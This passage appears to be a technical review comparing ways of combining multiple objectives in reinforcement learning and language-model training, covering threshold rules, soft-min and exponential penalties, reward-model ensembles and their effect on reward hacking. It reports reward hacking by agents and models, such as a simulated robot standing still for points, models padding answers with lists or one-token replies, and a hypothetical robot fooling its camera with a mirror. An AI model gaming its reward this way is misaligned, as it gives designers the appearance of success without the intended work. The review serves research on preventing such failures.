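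The weighted sum did best with unbreakable bottles, where the shortcut does no lasting harm. Its final scores on the other three tasks are consistent with taking the harmful shortcuts. In the doors task, for example, leaving two doors open saves 2 steps but loses 20 points, which accounts for the drop from 43 to 25.

### Stalling with two bottles

The threshold agent fell furthest behind in the breakable-bottle task because it sometimes got stuck. While exploring, it would pick up a second bottle by chance. It could only move left, move right or pick up a bottle, so it couldn't put one down, and any trip to the destination then risked breaking one.

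Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold allows an expected loss of 0.1 bottles. Carrying two bottles to the destination has an expected loss of 0.27, which exceeds the threshold, while waiting has an expected loss of zero. Waiting reduces the primary objective by 1 point per step, but the rule uses that objective only to choose among actions that meet the threshold, so the agent keeps waiting.

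Under SFELLA, an agent holding two bottles at the start of the corridor has an expected primary value of about 43.6 if it goes ahead. The curve turns this into 3.80, and the risk of a breakage reduces the score by 0.31 to 3.49. Waiting indefinitely would push the primary value below zero, where the penalty grows exponentially, so the agent delivers the bottles. But it wouldn't normally pick up the second bottle, because from the start, carrying one at a time scores 3.61, compared with 3.44 for carrying both.

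As exploration faded, the threshold agent stopped picking up the second bottle and so no longer got stuck. In some runs, its primary score levelled off around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only around episode 4,000. Its alignment score also lagged by roughly 100 to 200 episodes. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, beyond which the agent has no reason to improve alignment. In the 2021 paper's tests with unbreakable bottles, however, SFELLA had the worse alignment scores of the two.

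Smith and colleagues accept that the threshold agent's stalling is probably the best behaviour if a minimum level of safety is essential and finishing the task is optional. For example, a robot that freezes while holding something fragile avoids dropping it. Their case for the smooth curve is stronger when delay is also harmful, or when the agent has to learn in the real world and every early mistake counts.

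### Breaking the curve into steps

To find out whether smoothness explained the faster learning, Smith and colleagues rounded the Q-values for one objective to the nearest multiple of a step size before applying SFELLA. With a step size of 10, for example, values of 36 and 43 both become 40. These are some of the scores during learning for breakable bottles, where the threshold rule scored 1.82:

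| Step size | Primary values rounded | Alignment values rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.47 | 6.61 |
| 1 | 6.37 | 4.08 |
| 100 | −40.38 | 1.39 |

Rounding to steps of 1 hardly affects primary values, which reach the tens, but it hides most differences in alignment, where a broken bottle counts for only 1. With steps of 100, every alignment value in this task rounds to zero, so the agent ignores breakages and scores about as well as the weighted sum. Rounding the primary values to steps of 100 gives the agent no reason to deliver anything.

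The experiment shows that SFELLA needs fine distinctions on both objectives, but it is weaker evidence that the threshold rule learns more slowly because it lacks them. A threshold is a single cutoff at a chosen value, whereas the rounding put many steps at multiples of the step size, regardless of whether those were good places for them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect that SFELLA might recover if they moved the steps to better places. The threshold rule also gives one objective strict priority, which rounding does not.

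Other tasks fit the prediction less well. Rounding alignment values to the nearest 1 slightly improved SFELLA's score, from about 28.0 to 28.8 with unbreakable bottles and from about 4.4 to 4.6 in the doors task. The box task is weak evidence either way, because SFELLA scored about −18 even with the finest steps and with rewards rescaled to help it.

Smoothness alone can't explain the original result, because SFELLA lost its advantage with breakable bottles when the agents applied the same smooth curve to single rewards. Smith and colleagues found that SFELLA also did much worse than the threshold rule in the doors task under this change. They argue that curving the rewards makes an agent learn faster from losses and more slowly from gains.

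A more direct test would keep the strict priority and either move the threshold or gradually soften it into a curve. If the stalling disappeared as the threshold softened, that would be good evidence for the proposed cause.

### A tuned threshold and an untuned curve

The threshold rule had an advantage in this comparison because its designers had already tuned it for these tasks at their original reward scales, while SFELLA had no such tuning. This makes SFELLA's result with breakable bottles more impressive and its failure in the box task weaker evidence against it. A practical argument for the curve is that, with many objectives, a designer using thresholds would have to find a suitable one for almost every objective.

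SFELLA had a different advantage, because Smith and colleagues chose it from their four curves for its results on these same tasks. The best of several candidates tends to look better than it is, so a fair test would use tasks that weren't used to choose it.

All four worlds are also tiny. The bottle tasks have at most 240 states, counting every combination of the agent's position, the bottles it holds, the bottles it has delivered and the tiles with bottles on them. An agent can therefore keep a separate estimate for each action in each state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so correcting an estimate for one state can introduce an error in another. A small error can flip a decision under a threshold, and an estimate of −5 instead of −3 raises the penalty under SFELLA from 19 to 147. The results from small tables don't show which problem would be worse with a neural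 network.

### Work since 2022

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes further weaknesses in Q-learning with thresholds, using a maze in which the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and the threshold is also 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leaves the agent one step from the goal is worth only 9. Every action except the last therefore misses the threshold, and the agent rushes to the goal, ignoring bad tiles. Without discounting, every action is worth 10 as long as the goal remains reachable, so the agent can wander forever and still meet the threshold.

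Tercan and Prabhu keep the thresholds but replace Q-learning with an algorithm that adjusts a two-layer neural network directly, improving one objective at a time. Like the projection method of Qiu and colleagues, it changes any update that would harm a higher-priority objective, but it can also leave a safety margin. In the type of maze where threshold Q-learning fails, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another maze, where the first priority was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 runs did.

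Their algorithm also found the best option in a task with six objectives, given a suitable margin, while threshold Q-learning did not. These results suggest that some of the trouble comes from combining thresholds with Q-learning, and that a designer who wants a hard limit may be able to keep it. But four successes in ten is still too few for a safety requirement, and Tercan and Prabhu did not compare their method with SFELLA.

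Researchers have therefore trained neural networks with threshold rules, but nobody seems to have published a replication of the comparison between SFELLA and the threshold rule using deep networks. Repeating the original test should be fairly easy, since both bottle tasks are now in MO-Gymnasium, an open library of multi-objective problems. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakable Bottles* page, that version gives the agent three separate rewards where Smith and colleagues used two, so an exact replication would first have to combine two of the three.

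## Whether balancing prevents the pursuit of one objective at the others' expense

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward only approximates what the designer wants, and an agent that maximises it hard enough tends to find the cases where the two differ, which researchers call reward hacking. The safety argument for balancing is that an agent with several objectives and diminishing returns on each gains little from driving any one of them to an extreme, so it has less incentive to exploit the flaws in any single measure.

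Suppose the household robot counts clean rooms with a camera and discovers that driving back and forth in front of a mirror raises the count to 1,000. The trick uses 2 units of charge and changes plan B's values from (3, 6) to (1, 1,000). Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the trick scores 1,001 and B scores 9. Under the exponential rule at β = 1, the trick scores −0.37 and B scores −0.05, so the robot sticks to B. SFELLA protects less well because its logarithm keeps rising as the count grows. The trick scores 7.6 and B scores 3.3, so the robot chooses the trick.

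If the trick used no battery charge, the exponential rule would favor it too, since (3, 1,000) scores slightly higher than (3, 6). The curve limits how much an agent will sacrifice for a false reading, but it doesn't prevent false readings from counting. It also shifts the incentive toward the lowest measure. At B, 95% of the incentive is to raise the battery measure, so the argument holds only if the lowest measure is sound.

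Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this argument. Researchers can check whether balancing prevents neglect by recording the agent's score on every objective in its reward, but they need a standard that the agent never optimised to check whether balancing protects against flawed measures.

### A curious agent's energy and health

Al-Husaini and Rolf looked for neglect of objectives in two grid worlds, one of 7 by 7 tiles and one of 7 by 20. The agent starts in a walled-off corner with a few small resources and can leave it to look for three richer tiles, though some tiles on the way do damage. Its energy level drops by 0.1 with every move. It also has a level of physical health and a curiosity reward that is higher on tiles it has rarely visited.

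One agent maximised a weighted sum. The other used C-MORE, the exponential rule with priority constants, set to 5 for each bodily need and 0 for curiosity. Each agent faced both worlds twice, once with energy and health added together as a single need and once with the two kept separate. Every setting had 10 runs of 100,000 steps. The table gives the share of steps during which the agent's total on a need was significantly negative:

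| World | Need | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Combined | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small | Energy | 96.5% | 1.7% |
| | Health | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Large | Combined | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large | Energy | 96.8% | 9.9% |
| | Health | 57.5% | 2.2% |

When energy was a separate objective, the weighted-sum agent neglected it almost all the time and gained little from doing so. In the small world, C-MORE found the rich tiles sooner and more consistently. In the large world, the two agents discovered about the same amount, though the weighted-sum agent had trouble finding the third tile. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, because the weighted-sum agent collected the curiosity reward without making more of the useful discoveries the reward was meant to encourage.

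The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the soft-min, because the C-MORE agent had priority constants as well as an exponential curve. Al-Husaini and Rolf did not run an exponential agent without the constants, and they don't state the weights in the linear agent's sum. Those weights matter because the curiosity reward can approach 7.9 per step, while the richest tile in the large world gives 3 on each need. With equal weights, curiosity would dominate the sum, and a smaller weight on curiosity might have been enough to keep the linear agent healthy.

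The published curiosity formula also does not match the reported results. With the constants given, it is positive on every tile and varies only between about 7.5 and 7.9, yet in the small world with combined needs, the weighted-sum agent's curiosity total was significantly negative for 23% of the steps. The experiment must therefore have used a different formula or different constants, which makes it harder to judge how strongly curiosity competed with the needs.

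### Why adding log-sigmoids acts like a logical "and"

A study of language models had already compared a curved sum with a straight one, and it judged the results with a model that the training never optimised. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the usual way of learning a reward from human preferences. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is

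σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

For each prompt, they choose a reference response that is good enough. They then replace the reward r with

u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

Each u is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good enough on both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so adding the u's ranks responses by their chance of being both helpful and harmless.

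Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw rewards, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39 for both responses, so a plain sum scores them equally. The chance of beating the reference on both properties is 81% for the first response and about 45% for the second.

The curve has diminishing returns. Its slope falls from 0.99 five points below the reference to 0.5 at the reference and 0.007 five points above it. Far above the reference, u is almost exactly −exp(−(r − r_ref)), which is MORE's curve. The rule resembles a soft-min only once at least one property is good enough, because u is nearly a straight line far below the reference, and a model that fails badly on two properties can still trade one for the other at almost one to one.

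Wang and colleagues expect the flat part to reduce reward hacking. Training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. At a penalty strength of 1, improving a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the response about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1% more likely under the transformed reward. A person would hardly notice the improvement, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

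To test this, researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless in dialogue. A reward model with 220 million parameters supplied the rewards, and a much larger one judged the results. A response counted as a win if it scored above the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums, and the gap grew as training moved the model further from its starting point.

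Training on one property at a time with the raw reward also encouraged shortcuts. Models trained for helpfulness increasingly wrote lists, and models trained for harmlessness repeatedly told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transformed reward substantially reduced both habits. This is direct evidence that a flattening reward curve can limit reward hacking, but it doesn't test balancing, because each model was trained on only one objective.

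The cleanest test of the combined rule involved no further training. Wang and colleagues drew up to 191 responses from the original model and kept the one with the highest combined score. The transformed sum again did better. Because only the scoring rule differed, the test isolates the effect of the transformation, although MORE uses a different one. The test also suited the rule, because the rule's reference point in this experiment, the original model's median, was also the pass mark. The larger judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could share any errors in that data.

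The reference matters as much as the curve. In a further test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, and applying the curve with the reference fixed at zero gave worse results than using the raw reward.

### Molecules with several requirements

The most direct test of a soft-min comes from drug design. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to improve a molecule's weak properties while preserving its good ones and changing its structure little. One task combines heart toxicity risk, liver toxicity risk and general drug-likeness.

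They use two training methods. GRPO combines a molecule's scores into one reward and compares it with the rewards of other molecules generated from the same prompt. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, compares each property separately and normally adds the results. Gao and colleagues replace the average with a geometric mean in GRPO and with a soft-min in GDPO. If Aₚ is a molecule's advantage on property p, the soft-min is

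A = −ln[exp(−A₁) + exp(−A₂) + …]

This is m at β = 1, apart from a constant. Suppose one molecule has advantages of 1.5, 0 and −1.5 on three properties, and another has 0 on all three. Both average zero, but the soft-min is −1.74 for the first and −1.10 for the second, so training favours the balanced molecule.

A success means that every weak property improves by a set margin while the others stay within their margins. A strict success means that every property reaches its final target. Similarity compares the new molecule's structure with the old one's. For a Mistral model with about seven billion parameters, the averages over five tasks were:

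| Method | Combination | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Average | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean with sigmoids | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO | Average | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO | Soft-min | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO | Soft-min with sigmoids | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

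Training on the average made the model worse than it was before training. With GDPO, switching from the average to the soft-min nearly quadrupled the success rate, before any other change to the scores. This is the best available evidence that the soft-min itself can prevent the model from pursuing one objective at the others' expense, although the table has only one figure per setting and no measure of spread across repeated runs.

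The sigmoids were a separate improvement. They score each property from 0 to 1, with 0.5 at the required improvement. A property that misses this target by a full margin scores about 0.007. If a molecule's other two properties score 1, its average is 0.67, higher than the 0.5 of a molecule that just meets all three targets. The geometric mean reverses this order, giving the first molecule 0.19 and the second 0.5. Because the logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms, the geometric mean ranks molecules much as Wang and colleagues rank responses, by adding log-sigmoids.

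The geometric mean did about as well as the soft-min, so the results support penalizing low scores in general more than using the exponential specifically. The two full versions also raised the success rate on less familiar combinations of properties, from 24.4% to 39.5% with GRPO and to 38.3% with GDPO.

These results can show whether the model neglected an objective, but not whether it exploited errors in the scoring, because the same software calculated the properties for both training and the final scores. If the software wrongly rated a toxic molecule as safe, the model could learn to exploit that error, and the test would count the molecule as a success. Similarity to the original molecule is a partial exception, because the published reward formula includes only the properties. The model raised some scores by rewriting the molecule when trained with the average, but kept most of the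 structure when trained with the soft-min.

### A robot that stands still

In *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025) apply a related rule to simulated robots. The designer expresses each objective as a fulfilment value between 0 and 1 and combines these values in a formula with "and", "or" and priorities. An "and" is a power mean with p ≤ 0, and most of the experiments use the geometric mean (p = 0) or the harmonic mean (p = −1). The agent applies the formula to its long-term estimates for each objective.

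To give an objective lower priority, the designer gives it a head start of δ, which turns a fulfilment f into (f + δ)/(1 + δ). In a moon-landing task, δ is 0.5 for saving fuel, so an agent that saves none still scores a third on that objective. The agent therefore learns to approach the pad and land before it learns to save fuel. C-MORE does the reverse by giving the important objectives an artificial deficit.

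A power mean also guarantees a minimum. If n fulfilments have a power mean of y, each of them is at least

[n(yᵖ − 1) + 1]^(1/p)

With two objectives and p = −2, a score of 0.5 guarantees at least 0.38 on each, while an ordinary average of 0.5 guarantees nothing. At a score of 0.9, the guarantees are 0.82 and 0.8, so the curve makes little difference once both objectives are doing well. (The paper gives 0.38 as the guarantee for a score of 0.9, but its own formula gives 0.82.)

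The clearest evidence about reward hacking comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot meant to move forward. Its standard reward is 1 per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Without the new formula, agents often collected about 1,000 points by standing still. Under the formula, this behaviour scored 0.00004. After 48,000 training steps, agents trained with the formula averaged 2,289 on the standard reward, compared with 750 for agents trained without it, over 10 runs each.

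The agents trained with the formula scored higher on a reward they hadn't trained on, which is a better test than scoring them on their own training reward. But besides using the power mean, El Mabsout and colleagues had rescaled the rewards and chosen new objectives, which covered the speed of each part of the robot and the effort of each joint. Their formula had no bonus for staying upright, so agents no longer gained anything by standing still. Training a third group on the plain average of the new fulfilments would have shown how much the power mean contributed.

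The method also learned quickly in the landing task, reaching the target score after 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for the best rival. El Mabsout and colleagues concede that the method's performance after long training is lower.

### When language models improve only the easy objectives

Lu and Jiang derived the rule that links an objective's progress to its covariance with the total. They also compared nine ways of combining objectives, along with a new method of their own. They trained language models on mathematics problems with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy requires the right answer, clarity requires visible steps, and conciseness requires a response shorter than the average so far, so the length limit falls as responses get shorter.

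In the study, an objective counts as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than random fluctuation would explain, while another objective improves. Across ten methods and three models, 19 of the 30 runs met this definition, and accuracy was the objective that suffered in all 19. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3 model, only the plain sum caused interference.

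To check that the fall in accuracy came from combining objectives, Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.36 when it trained on the sum of all three rewards. Summing the rewards lowered accuracy even though the objectives seldom pushed the model's parameters in opposing directions.

The method in the study most similar to the exponential rule is a version of smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. On the same Qwen2.5 model, its final accuracy of 0.44 was among the best, but this was at least 0.10 below its peak. The new method reached an accuracy of 0.42, and the Tchebycheff version's responses were three to four times as long.

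Balancing failed on a test of following instructions. The three rewards were for meeting the user's constraints, for helpfulness and for conciseness. The model learned to give one-token responses, which scored 1 on conciseness, 0 on helpfulness and 0.24 on constraints. The plain sum scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.69. Once every response is a single token, all earn the same helpfulness reward, so a heavier weight on helpfulness gives the model nothing to learn from.

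This result counts against one way of implementing a soft-min, but it is weaker evidence against the exponential rule itself. The exponential rule sets an objective's weight from its current value. In the version Lu and Jiang used, the logarithm of each weight grows at every training step in proportion to the gap between the objective's average and its best result so far. An objective that lagged early therefore keeps its extra weight after it recovers, until the others have accumulated as much. Training was otherwise the same as for the sum, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule, but the rule tested was not MORE.

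The helpfulness reward was a crude measure because it counted words, up to a limit of 150. Two of the other methods scored 1.00 on it while meeting only about half the constraints. A model that balanced these rewards perfectly would have written responses of suitable length, but those responses might not have been good.

The new method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when that objective's covariance with the training signal falls below a target. At the highest target, COVER raised final accuracy on the mathematics problems from 0.36 to 0.44, and accuracy ended 0.10 below its peak instead of 0.15. At that target, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, and conciseness dropped from 0.96 to 0.86.

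COVER didn't help when an objective collapsed quickly. In a summarisation task, with or without COVER, outputs shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05. Coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, but in that time COVER had raised its share of the total weight only from a third to 35%. A fixed curve would respond at once, but Lu and Jiang did not test one here.

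### Keeping a balance over long runs

Most of these language-model experiments score single responses, so they could miss an agent that balances its objectives at first but drifts toward one of them over hours of work. Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested for this drift in *BioBlue*, a set of simple simulations in which a language model has to keep needs within target ranges or divide its effort between goals with diminishing returns. Models often started well, then began to maximise one objective and neglect the others, and they rarely recovered.

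*BioBlue* is evidence that models can drift toward pursuing one objective at the others' expense even when they handle the same task correctly at first. It doesn't show that concave training rewards would prevent this, because Pihlakas and colleagues observed existing models and did not train any with a different reward. The drift could come from how developers combined rewards or from a model's tendency to repeat its last few actions.

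A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same objectives, one with a plain sum and one with a soft-min, and then run both on long tasks neither had seen. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The experiments on dialogues, molecules and mathematics come closest in how they train models, but they don't measure behaviour over many steps.

The C-MORE agents kept their balance for 100,000 steps, but they applied the exponential rule every time they chose an action. A language model trained with a soft-min reward doesn't calculate the soft-min when it acts, so its behaviour depends on how well the training carries over to new situations. A developer could come closer to C-MORE by having the model propose several actions at each step and choosing among them with the curved rule, as Wang and colleagues did with whole responses. The rule would then still apply late in a long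 run if the system kept measuring every objective.

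## When the worst objective is nearly hopeless, badly measured or one of many

The exponential rule gives the lowest objective the most weight, even if the agent cannot improve it. The main objection to the rule is that one bad objective could therefore dominate the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the household robot has a third objective, the condition of a carpet with an old stain, and its value is −5 whatever the robot does. At β = 1, the stain adds exp(5), or about 148.4, to every plan's penalty. Plan A then scores −149.41, B −148.47 and C −148.49, so the robot still picks B. An objective that no action can change adds the same amount to every plan's penalty, so it doesn't affect which plan the robot picks.

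Strict maximin does worse here. The lowest value is −5 under all three plans, so they tie, and the robot has no reason to prefer any of them to standing still. Leximin's tie-breaker avoids this. With a geometric mean of scores between 0 and 1, a score stuck at 0.01 doesn't change the ranking, because it scales every option equally, but a score stuck at 0 makes every option worth 0.

The stain can still slow learning. If the training algorithm follows the slope of the soft-min m, the battery's weight in that slope at B drops from 95% to 0.03%. The slope of S with respect to the battery stays the same, so an algorithm that follows S doesn't have this problem.

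### Small improvements to a bad objective

An objective that responds slightly is more dangerous. Suppose scrubbing can raise the carpet's value from −5 to −4.99. This reduces the penalty by

exp(5) − exp(4.99) ≈ 1.48

Raising the number of clean rooms from 2 to infinity reduces the penalty by only exp(−2), or about 0.135. The tiny improvement to the carpet reduces it by about eleven times as much. A robot at B would even run its battery flat to get that improvement, because a fall in the reserve from 3 to 0 adds only 0.95 to the penalty. Scrubbing will never achieve a value better than −4.99, because a value already includes all expected future reward.

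Estimation errors can create the same problem when the stain is permanent. B's lead over C is about 0.03, and an error of 0.0002 in the carpet's estimated value is enough to cancel it. Although the robot cannot change this objective, it can still affect the choice of plan unless the robot's estimates of it are almost identical for every plan.

Under SFELLA, going from 2 clean rooms to about 12 would match the improvement to the carpet. But if the carpet's value were −10, the same 0.01 improvement would be worth about 219, which no achievable number of clean rooms could match.

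Gao and colleagues point out that a geometric mean spreads the training signal more evenly than a very sharp soft-min. With scores of 0.1 and 0.9, its gradient with respect to the lower score is only nine times as large as its gradient with respect to the higher one.

Worst-case training of language models can also keep adding weight to a task the model cannot solve. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) derives an update for maximising the reward on the worst of several tasks. The update increases a task's weight when its reward is below the current weighted average. With equal weights and rewards of 0, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, so the first task gains weight. If the model never solves that task, its reward stays at 0 and its weight keeps growing, even though the model learns nothing from identical failures.

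### How noise lowers a value

Now suppose the robot can't measure an objective exactly. Its reading is V + ε, where V is the true value and ε is a random error with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a mean of zero and a variance of s². The average penalty over many readings is

E[exp(−β(V + ε))] = exp(−βV)·exp(β²s²/2) = exp(−β(V − βs²/2))

The first step uses the standard formula for the average exponential of a normal variable. The result equals the penalty for an exactly measured value that is βs²/2 lower. The errors don't cancel because a reading that is too low raises the penalty more than a reading that is too high by the same amount reduces it.

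If the noise in the battery gauge has a standard deviation of 2 and β = 1, the robot treats a reserve of 3 as if it were 1. If the noise is the same under every plan, this has the same effect as a C-MORE constant of 2, which is enough to make the robot switch from B to C. More generally, when two objectives are equally well satisfied, the agent puts more effort into the noisier one.

The effect is smaller for MORE agents, because their Q-values average many past rewards. If the robot first averages 100 independent readings, the variance falls from 4 to 0.04 and the shift from 2 to 0.02. Averaging doesn't correct a gauge that always reads 2 units too low.

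The shift can be useful if the noise differs between options. A robot choosing between two routes home might reasonably avoid the one whose battery use is harder to predict. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of caution for language-model training in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain and apply the exponential soft-min to its possible values. In the notation used here, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² gives an effective reward of μ − βσ²/2. Their derivation uses an opponent who incurs a penalty for making the estimate worse, like the one who changed the weights on the robot's objectives.

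### Taking the worst of several reward models

Developers often train several reward models to predict the same human preferences and then combine their scores. They can use the soft-min, the average or the minimum, as they can with multiple objectives. If one reward model gives a low score and the others give high ones, either it or the others may be wrong, whereas separate objectives can have different values without any of them being wrong.

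Early results favoured combining scores cautiously. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used a much larger model in place of human judgement. In one test, they generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, the larger model's score eventually fell if they selected on the average, but not if they selected on the minimum. In reinforcement learning, preventing this fall with the minimum also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. They warned that using the minimum could be conservative enough to reduce performance.

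*Helping or Herding?* (2023) also used groups of five models but found the minimum "inferior to the alternatives" overall. The differences were small, and the minimum did slightly better than the average with smaller models on one summarisation task. Pretraining the models separately helped more. On that task, the average of five separately pretrained models reached a win rate of 90%, compared with 87.3% for models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

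When all the reward models made the same mistake, no way of combining their scores helped. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Every reward model gave the lists high scores, so the minimum score was high too.

Recent results are mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested the average minus a multiple of the variance, which Hahami and colleagues show is the soft-min under a normal distribution. It used three smaller reward models whose total size matched that of a single larger one. The three models together did worse than the single model in all four summarisation settings, with a win rate of 6.1% against 21.0% in the worst case. They did better in both general-instruction settings, at 38.3% against 26.9%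 and 46.9% against 42.3%. Four of the six results for the three models come from a single training run, and the comparison did not include the plain minimum.

Hahami and colleagues explain that a minimum can do worse than an average when the group is small or its members make similar errors, because the minimum ignores every score except the lowest. A sharp soft-min is also sensitive to a single low outlier. With five models, the variance estimate used in the variance formula is typically off by about 71%. The formula can also be too pessimistic. If eight models score a response at 2 and two score it at −2, the formula gives about −3.1 at β = 3, which is lower than any of the ten scores, while the soft-min gives about −1.5.

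Theorists have justified both averaging and taking the minimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training gains carry over to the true reward when the learned reward is close enough to it, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead takes the minimum over rewards inferred from several trained models.

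Adding more models has limited value if their errors are correlated. For J models with equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the number of independent models that would make the average equally accurate:

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

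The remaining error matters more when there are more responses to choose from, because the highest-scoring response is often one that the models overrate. If the average score's error has a variance of 1 and no constant bias, Afrin and Shihab's bound on the expected overrating is √(2 ln K) for K responses, or about 3.0 for 100 responses and 4.3 for 10,000.

### Many objectives and duplicates

Under the exponential rule, the worst objective can also be outweighed when there are many others. At β = 1, an objective at 0 has a penalty of 1 and an objective at 3 has a penalty of about 0.05, so 20 objectives at 3 together weigh about as much as one at 0. With 25 objectives at 3, a small loss on the worst one lowers the total penalty if each of the others gains the same amount. If the objectives stand for people, this is the outcome that defenders of maximin want to rule out. In general, it takes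 exp(βd) objectives at one level to balance a single objective that is d units worse, so at β = 3 it would take about 8,100 objectives at 3 to balance one at 0.

Maximin has more trouble with noise as the number of objectives grows. Suppose 20 objectives all have a true value of 3, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest reading is about 1.1 on average, so the agent keeps trying to improve whichever objective got the worst reading. The soft-min at β = 1 averages about 2.5.

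Designers may also accidentally count the same thing twice, such as by measuring cleanliness with two cameras. An exact duplicate has no effect under maximin. In a weighted sum, it doubles the objective's weight, and duplicating the battery objective would make the robot switch from A to B. Under the exponential rule, a duplicate also doubles the objective's term, which is equivalent to a C-MORE constant of (ln 2)/β, or 0.69 at β = 1. With this rule, the robot would switch from B to C only with five copies of the battery objective.

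Partial duplicates are harder to spot. Two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to only 1.05 independent judges by Afrin and Shihab's formula, but the exponential sum counts them as two objectives. A sensible approach is to average all measures of the same objective before applying the curve across objectives, though the designer must still decide which measures measure the same objective.

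### When every action does some harm

With enough objectives, almost any action will make at least one of them worse. Suppose each action has an independent 10% chance of harming each objective. The chance that an action harms none is 81% with two objectives, 12% with 20 and 0.5% with 50. If doing nothing scores zero on every objective, maximin rejects any action that scores below zero on even one. Smith and colleagues call this "decision paralysis" and suggest that it may explain why the threshold agent stalled with two bottles.

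Under the exponential rule, gains on other objectives can make up for a small loss on one. With 1 added to each term, a loss of 0.1 on one objective lowers the total by 0.105, and a gain of 1 on another raises it by 0.63. Unlike SFELLA, however, the exponential rule limits how large a loss these gains can make up for. No single gain can raise the total by more than 1, so a gain on one other objective can never make up for a loss of more than ln 2, or 0.69. Gains on 20 other objectives can make up for a loss of at most ln 21, or about 3.

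Smith and colleagues propose that a paralysed agent should ask a human when the curved rule rejects an action that a weighted sum would choose and there is no other usable plan. Suppose the robot's only available action gains 10 clean rooms and loses 2.5 units of charge. A sum with equal weights scores the action at 7.5, while the exponential rule scores it at about −10.2, so the robot asks. If the action gained only one room, both rules would favour doing nothing and the robot wouldn't ask.

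This limits questions to cases where a human's judgement could change the outcome, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the answers could also help tune the agent's goals. They have not tested the proposal. They used agents with at most three objectives, so they couldn't see how often an agent with dozens would ask.

The proposal would miss the stained carpet case. The two rules differ on scrubbing, but scrubbing is a usable plan, so the robot would continue without asking. Dropping the second condition would make the robot ask here, but also whenever the weighted sum ranked A first and the exponential rule ranked B first. As a compromise, the robot could ask when a single objective accounts for almost all of the difference between two plans and the actual improvement on that objective is tiny.

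### Limiting the damage

Designers can limit the influence of a nearly hopeless objective by lowering β or changing the curve for very low values. The table compares the improvement in the carpet from −5 to −4.99 with an unlimited improvement in another objective that starts at 2:

| Rule | Carpet improvement | Unlimited improvement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1.48 | 0.135 | 10.9 |
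| The same, with a straight line below −2 | 0.074 | 0.135 | 0.55 |
| Log-sigmoid with its reference at 0 | 0.0099 | 0.127 | 0.08 |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.819 | 0.002 |

The straight line keeps the slope that the exponential has at −2, so the penalty still grows, but at a constant rate. A flat cap would treat all values below −2 alike. The robot would then ignore the carpet, but it would also have no reason to stop the value from falling from −5 to −50. A straight line is therefore safer for an objective that can still get worse. But if two objectives are both below −2, the robot will trade one for the other at a fixed rate, however bad either becomes.

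Lowering β solves more of the problem but weakens protection against losses. At β = 0.1, gauge noise with a standard deviation of 2 shifts the battery's value by only 0.2, but two objectives at the same level together outweigh a third that is 3 units worse.

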